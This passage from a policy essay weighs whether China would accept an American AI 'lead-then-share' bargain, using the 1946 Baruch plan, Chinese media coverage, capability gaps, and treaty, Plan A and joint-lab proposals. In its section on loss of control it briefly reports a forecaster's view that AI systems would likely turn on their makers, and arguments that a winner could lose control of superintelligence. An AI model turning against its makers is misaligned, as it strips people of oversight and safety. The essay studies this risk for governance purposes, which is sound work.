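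Cai Cuihong looked for areas of cooperation in which neither country would have to reveal its most sensitive technology, and she did not expect cooperation on advanced chips or training data soon. Neither Xiao nor Lu and Cai demanded an end to chip controls as a condition for talking about safety, whereas Chinese officials reportedly did in Geneva in 2024. Their proposals would therefore be easier for an American government to accept, but they would also leave both countries free to keep building more powerful AI, which a lead-then-share proposal is supposed to restrain. Nobody in this group suggests that China should accept such a restraint in return for American benefits.

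### Western essays in the Chinese media

Most Chinese readers do not get their ideas about American AI plans from academic journals. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) examined 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four Western essays. Calvin Duff is a British diplomat who did the study while on sabbatical, during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two of the essays were Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. The third, *AI 2027*, is a scenario about a race between America and China to build superintelligence. The fourth, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that countries could deter one another from building it.

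Duff found that 85% of the articles and posts took no position on the essay. Many presented its warnings with some urgency. On Zhihu, a popular question-and-answer site, one user compared humanity to people in the back of a car discussing dinner while the front goes over a cliff. The WeChat account AI Era, which has millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters of chip controls against China.

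This sympathy is less surprising given that most of the Chinese articles and posts left out the competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Only 43% mentioned it. The figure was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18%, or about four articles, for *The Adolescence of Technology*. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm replaced the party's name with "large state entities". AI Era published a shortened timeline of *AI 2027* that did not discuss China.

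Many readers therefore learned why Amodei thinks AI is dangerous without learning that he regards their government as one of the dangers. The neutral coverage shows that people in China are interested in Western worries about losing control of AI, and Duff reasonably concludes that Chinese experts would already know these worries when they arrived at talks. The coverage shows very little about how the same people would react to the adversarial parts of the essays. Someone who liked the edited version might feel misled after reading the original.

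The study also barely covers the bargain itself. Duff did not include *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei set out the entente strategy, and of the four essays he studied, only *Situational Awareness* contains a clear lead-then-share proposal. He found 13 Chinese articles about it, some published about a year after the essay, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well and Chinese readers had become interested in his investments.

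Duff thinks editors and individual writers probably made the cuts themselves, because the original essays are freely accessible in mainland China and some Chinese articles discuss the rivalry openly. They may have been avoiding trouble, or thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. If they were mainly being cautious, the tone could change quickly once the government showed that criticism was welcome. Duff found no organised official line on these essays when he published his study in May.

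### How far scholars and media reveal leaders' views

Chinese scholars work under censorship, and one who argued that the United States deserved to lead in AI would probably struggle to get published. Their agreement about American motives is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Lu and Cai end by praising one of Xi's foreign policy initiatives, but many Chinese academics do this, so readers can infer little from it about what the two believe. Statements that fit less well with official optimism deserve more weight, such as Cai Cuihong's warning that sanctions could leave China permanently behind.

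The intended audience also matters, since Xiao and Di described much the same policy very differently. Xiao, writing in English for *China Daily*, a state newspaper with many foreign readers, presented Chinese help for developing countries as a contribution to the public good. Di, writing in Chinese for a university monthly, described the spread of Chinese AI as a land grab. Di's essay is available to English readers only because the newsletter *Sinification* translated it, and translators tend to look for essays that are striking or whose authors are well connected. People who rely on English versions may therefore think Chinese opinion is more polite or more aggressive than it is.

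Even a frank scholar may have little influence. Di often talks with officials from the Foreign Ministry and the state planning commission, so they may hear his views, but he may also be repeating theirs. According to Duff's summary of work by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation, Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates about AI and bring them into regulation-making. Duff suggests that contributors to outlets such as AI Era could influence officials and AI companies in this way, for example by persuading them that very powerful AI may arrive soon and be hard to control.

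This may help explain why a Western worry about loss of control eventually appeared in a speech by Xi, but it is less useful for predicting how China would answer an American offer. Regulators can borrow a foreign idea about testing models without giving anything up. A bargain with Washington would affect China's military position and chip industry, so Xi and a few senior colleagues would presumably make the decision. Those leaders can also read the original essays. When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the Commerce Ministry focused on his request for tighter chip controls, the kind of passage that Chinese editors had often left out of his earlier work.

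## What differs from 1946 and which terms a rival might accept

Chinese leaders would judge a real American offer partly by what they could achieve without it, and China is much further along in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic technology in 1946. As before, accepting makes sense only if the chance of delivery, p, exceeds (O − F) / (S − F), where S is the value of a completed deal, F the value of a broken one and O the value of refusing. But all four quantities are probably different for China than they were for the Soviet Union.

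### A lead of months instead of a monopoly

The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946 and needed three more years to test one. China already has models close to the best American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The gap was smaller in cyber skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported a British government finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.

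Other analysts compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. The gap on hard tasks can be larger than the average. In July, American and British government testers had Kimi K3, a new model from China's Moonshot, attack a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). The overall gap could also grow again. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

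A short lead raises O and so makes refusal more attractive, but how much depends on what the second-place country ends up with. Although the Soviet Union got its bomb four years after the United States, it could soon deter an American attack. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a country eight months behind might never get a comparable deterrent, and O would be low despite the small gap.

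Chinese leaders do not appear to see their position that way. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of an American proposal, adds that China leads the United States in batteries, rare earths, industrial robots and electricity production. A government with those strengths may not believe falling slightly behind in AI would ruin it.

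### Private companies and published models

Truman could have ordered government plants to stop making bombs, but an American president who promised China an AI slowdown would need private companies to carry it out. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Congress controls legislation and spending, that companies could go to court, and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Baruch's offer also depended on Congress, but the owners of the atomic plants could not have sued, and this difference lowers p.

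Beijing has a similar problem, though it has more power over its companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Some of the Chinese developers have shareholders to satisfy. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July (CAISI, 2026).

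Chinese companies publish models, so outsiders can already study much of what they have made. China would therefore give up less in an early exchange of information than the Soviet Union would have, which raises F. But Washington also has less to offer a country that can already use good free models, and that lowers S.

American restraint might lower O as well. Daniel Kokotajlo led the work on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China. He argued in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. This is plausible for new methods, but China could still close most of the remaining gap by using what American companies have already discovered.

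### Civilian value

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because the same models that could help an army could also cure diseases and make a country rich. Countries that give up missiles, by contrast, can spend the money on something else. A general ban on advanced AI has a lower S than a ban on atomic weapons had in 1946, when atomic power stations were only a plan.

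In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think governments could avoid this cost by restricting only superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. Goldstein and Salib's view fits the present industry better, since American companies sell their most advanced models, or close variants of them, to ordinary customers.

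AI's civilian value also gives Washington more to share than it had in 1946. But a benefit raises S only if China could not have developed it itself or bought it elsewhere.

### Trade dependence

Su and Jia included trade among their reasons for rejecting the Cold War comparison, and trade gives China a power that Stalin lacked. If the United States broke its promise, Beijing could withhold rare earths or electrical equipment that American companies need. This ability would raise F by giving China some compensation or leverage after a breach, and it might raise p if Washington wanted to avoid the retaliation.

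China still needs foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, so American controls also lower O. All three effects favour a deal, but they may not last. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that export controls have slowed China but cannot indefinitely stop it from acquiring more computing power. Every restriction also gives both countries a reason to depend less on each other.

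### Checking software

Baruch's inspectors would have looked for mines and factories, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy, and its abilities are hard to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and may therefore disagree about who is stronger. Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models already vary widely. If Beijing could not tell whether American companies were secretly training a better model, its estimate of p would be low, and Washington would have the same doubts about China.

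AI computers are much easier to check than uranium mines were in 1946. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could concentrate on data centres. An early survey of data centres would probably hurt China less than a survey of ore would have hurt the Soviet Union, because American officials did not know where the Soviet mines were, whereas today they can find most large data centres with satellites and power records. However, inspectors inside the buildings might learn valuable secrets, especially at sites with military uses.

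### The danger of losing control

Stalin had no reason to fear that Soviet bombs would act on their own. Kokotajlo regards this as an extreme difference between nuclear weapons and AI. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers if companies keep racing as they do now.

If Chinese leaders agreed, they would put a much lower value on refusing a deal. With the earlier figures of 80 for a deal that is kept (S), 10 for a broken deal (F) and 60 for refusing (O), China needs to be 71% sure that America will deliver. Fear of an uncontrolled race might lower O to 30. It would also lower F, perhaps to zero, because a broken deal would put China back in the same race. China would then need to be only about 38% sure.

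Katzke and Futerman describe this situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that both held back and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Unlike Stalin, who was determined to have the bomb, a government in a trust dilemma can be persuaded to hold back, provided it can check what the other is doing.

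Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. They start from two assumptions that supporters of a race already make, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rival would then have good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project succeeded. The winner might also lose control of a technology powerful enough to defeat a superpower. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the technology could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

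The argument changes how both governments should value O, but not what the United States would offer. It also depends heavily on the military assumption. If AI gives only a gradual advantage, Washington could give up a useful lead to avoid a danger it had exaggerated. Chinese leaders who doubt the assumption would see less need for an agreement, though also less reason to race. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

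Some evidence suggests that people in both countries take the risk seriously. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both countries had expressed concern about it. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019 and wants the two countries to cooperate on governing it. But talking about a danger requires little commitment, and Beijing has not shown how much it would give up to avoid it.

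### The limits of one case

AI differs from atomic energy in all these ways at once, and the Soviet refusal is a single case, so even if China refused a similar offer, nobody could tell from 1946 which of the differences had mattered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and examples of policies that failed. The acceptance condition is useful in this way because it shows which facts about China would matter, but its values for China have to come from evidence about China.

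### Equal limits and inspections

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would accept the same limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations in total and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model like it, though people could keep using existing models.

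The treaty would require countries to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored building. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access. The treaty would also prohibit some research, because better methods could make a small amount of computing power dangerous. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce that ban.

The governing council would begin with only the United States and China as members, so neither could be outvoted, as the Soviet Union expected to be under Baruch's plan. This also means the council could do little if they disagreed about whether one had cheated. Scher and colleagues partly address this problem by letting each country make its own checks.

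Those checks would raise p, because China could see whether American companies had stopped. Simultaneous limits would also raise F, because if the agreement collapsed after a year, American companies would not have spent that year training much better models. China might still complain that the United States would keep its better existing models while Chinese companies could not train equivalents, much as it complained about the test ban in 1963.

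Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its lead under the treaty and acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence might kill everyone. A government less worried about that would see them as a very large sacrifice. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

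### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, wants the two countries to slow down without stopping for good. Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country would first declare its computing infrastructure, then both would pause the training of new models, and then they would negotiate. When training resumed, the leading companies would have to publish their algorithms. The two governments would cap the capabilities of new models and raise the cap together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, superintelligence arrives around 2040.

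Each country would send auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories. Kokotajlo's team thinks the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. The equipment does not yet exist in the required form, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that it will take one or two years to develop.

The plan's most unusual terms deal with what happens if a country breaks the agreement. The United States would build new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory. A country might also be able to turn off its rival's chips. For example, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, American chips might need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running.

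This resembles the strategic balance of plants in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, but destroying the new data centres would also return both countries roughly to where they started. If that worked, F would nearly equal O, the required p would be close to zero, and China could sign without trusting the United States very much.

Plan A would give Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up, and it would give China the power to cripple a large part of the American economy. Friedman argues that the terms most attractive to China are therefore the ones the United States is most likely to reject, while China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. He also doubts that Canada and Mongolia would agree to their roles in the plan.

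*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that while radar can detect missiles, only experts could say whether a rival was about to build dangerous AI, and they would probably disagree. A government might destroy its rival's data centres by mistake, or because its own economy depended less on such centres. The plan also has no agreed procedure for deciding which kinds of training to allow. In the scenario, the American president and Xi settle one dispute by shouting and bargaining. One of the plan's authors replied that this would still be better than the present situation and invited critics to suggest a better system.

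The authors do not think the plan is likely to happen. Rodriguez and Cox give their estimate as 5% to 20%, and Friedman quotes individual estimates of 3% to 15%. Friedman also cites the authors' estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

### A jointly owned laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose a different way to avoid a promise to share later. They would merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the merged laboratory enough money and chips to stay ahead of every competitor. It would develop one model and adapt it separately for American and Chinese use. The two countries would split the computing power for running the model about equally.

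A simpler proposal than a joint laboratory is for each country to give the other its best model. Copying the software would cost almost nothing, but a government could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. In a joint laboratory, Chinese researchers would help build the model and would know how good it was.

Joint ownership mainly raises F. If the United States pulled out after two years, China would keep what its researchers had learned and probably a copy of the model. The arrangement might also raise S, because China would be an equal owner instead of a customer whose access an American company could end.

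The United States would lose much of its lead at the start and could not recover it by leaving. Splitting the computing power equally would presumably mean sending China many of the chips that Washington now withholds. The joint laboratory would also have competitors, whereas Baruch's international authority would have been the only lawful operator of dangerous atomic plants. The arrangement would fail if a private company or a secret government project built something better.

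### Benefits before restraint

In 2024, Chinese officials reportedly asked for relief from the chip controls before they would discuss safety. Friedman suggests that Washington could offer some conditional relief as part of a gradual agreement. The effect of early benefits depends on when they arrive. In this illustration, they account for 10 of the 80 that the completed deal is worth to China.

| When China receives the benefits | S | F | O | p must exceed |
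|---|---|---|---|---|
| After it limits its AI | 80 | 10 | 60 | 0.71 |
| After it signs, but before it limits its AI | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Before it signs | 80 | 20 | 70 | 0.83 |

Benefits that China receives after signing raise F and make acceptance slightly easier. If China receives them before signing, they also raise O, because it can keep them and still refuse. An unconditional concession may improve relations in ways the formula leaves out, but by this calculation it makes a deal harder to reach.

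The United States would risk China taking the benefits and then leaving the agreement. It could limit the loss by offering things it can withdraw, such as rented computing power, though China would value those less because they can be withdrawn. Kokotajlo wants Washington to begin by regulating its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. This would be evidence that the United States was willing to accept limits, and Washington could reverse the rules if China did not follow.

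### Cheating after signing

Plan A estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. It also estimates that if China hid the rest and used them to build military AI, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. A better training method could shorten that time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement noted that if both governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

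The Chinese political system could make inspection harder. Friedman thinks Beijing would be good at directing companies and building infrastructure but much less suited to independent audits. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a study of another proposed AI treaty, argues that the treaty would struggle in China because its designers misunderstood how one-party systems work. American companies and agencies could cheat too, and a Chinese negotiator would want to know how inspectors would catch them.

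Washington also has to apply the acceptance condition to itself, using its own estimate of whether China will comply. Terms that protect China if the United States leaves the agreement, such as shared algorithms, often make the United States worse off if China cheats. Mutual inspection is an exception because it can raise each government's confidence that the other will comply.

### Spending the lead

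Giving up the lead would also mean losing the time for safety work that Aschenbrenner hopes to gain from it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Under Plan A, several companies in both countries would reach similar levels, so if the deal collapsed, any careful developer that slowed down would be overtaken by others.

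Forethought adds that computing power would keep growing during the agreement. If the deal then failed, companies could use all of it to develop AI much faster than they could have at the start. The plan to destroy new data centres is meant to prevent this, but it would have to work during a crisis between two nuclear powers.

The value of the lead depends on how long safety work would take. If six months is enough, giving up the lead could be a serious mistake. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade might not be enough for human researchers without help from AI. In that case the lead alone is far too short, and trading it for a longer slowdown sacrifices much less than it seems.

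### Waiting until both sides feel vulnerable

Washington could also wait. According to Hatz's summary of their study, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what would make AI stable.

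*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI already creates a kind of mutual vulnerability, because if one country aggressively tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. If the American and Chinese governments both believed this, the United States would have less to lose by negotiating now, because it could not safely use its lead to win outright. But the threat of sabotage has the same weakness as the threat in Plan A, since a government might misjudge how close its rival was.

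The nuclear example is also less encouraging than it looks. Governments began to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 19 years after the first Soviet test, and by then the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. The treaty also set no limit on the superpowers' weapons. AI may leave much less time to reach an agreement. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

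If China kept catching up, O would rise and Beijing would probably become less interested in a deal, while Washington could become more interested. One Plan A author made this point in reply to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, adding that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want an agreement. The United States might therefore be willing to offer equal terms only once China no longer needed them.

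The two governments could start testing inspections before they agree on any limits. Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. A similar experiment at one data centre in each country would show whether inspectors could tell when a data centre was training a new model. Both governments would need to know that before they accepted a larger deal, and the experiment would reveal little about either country's best models.
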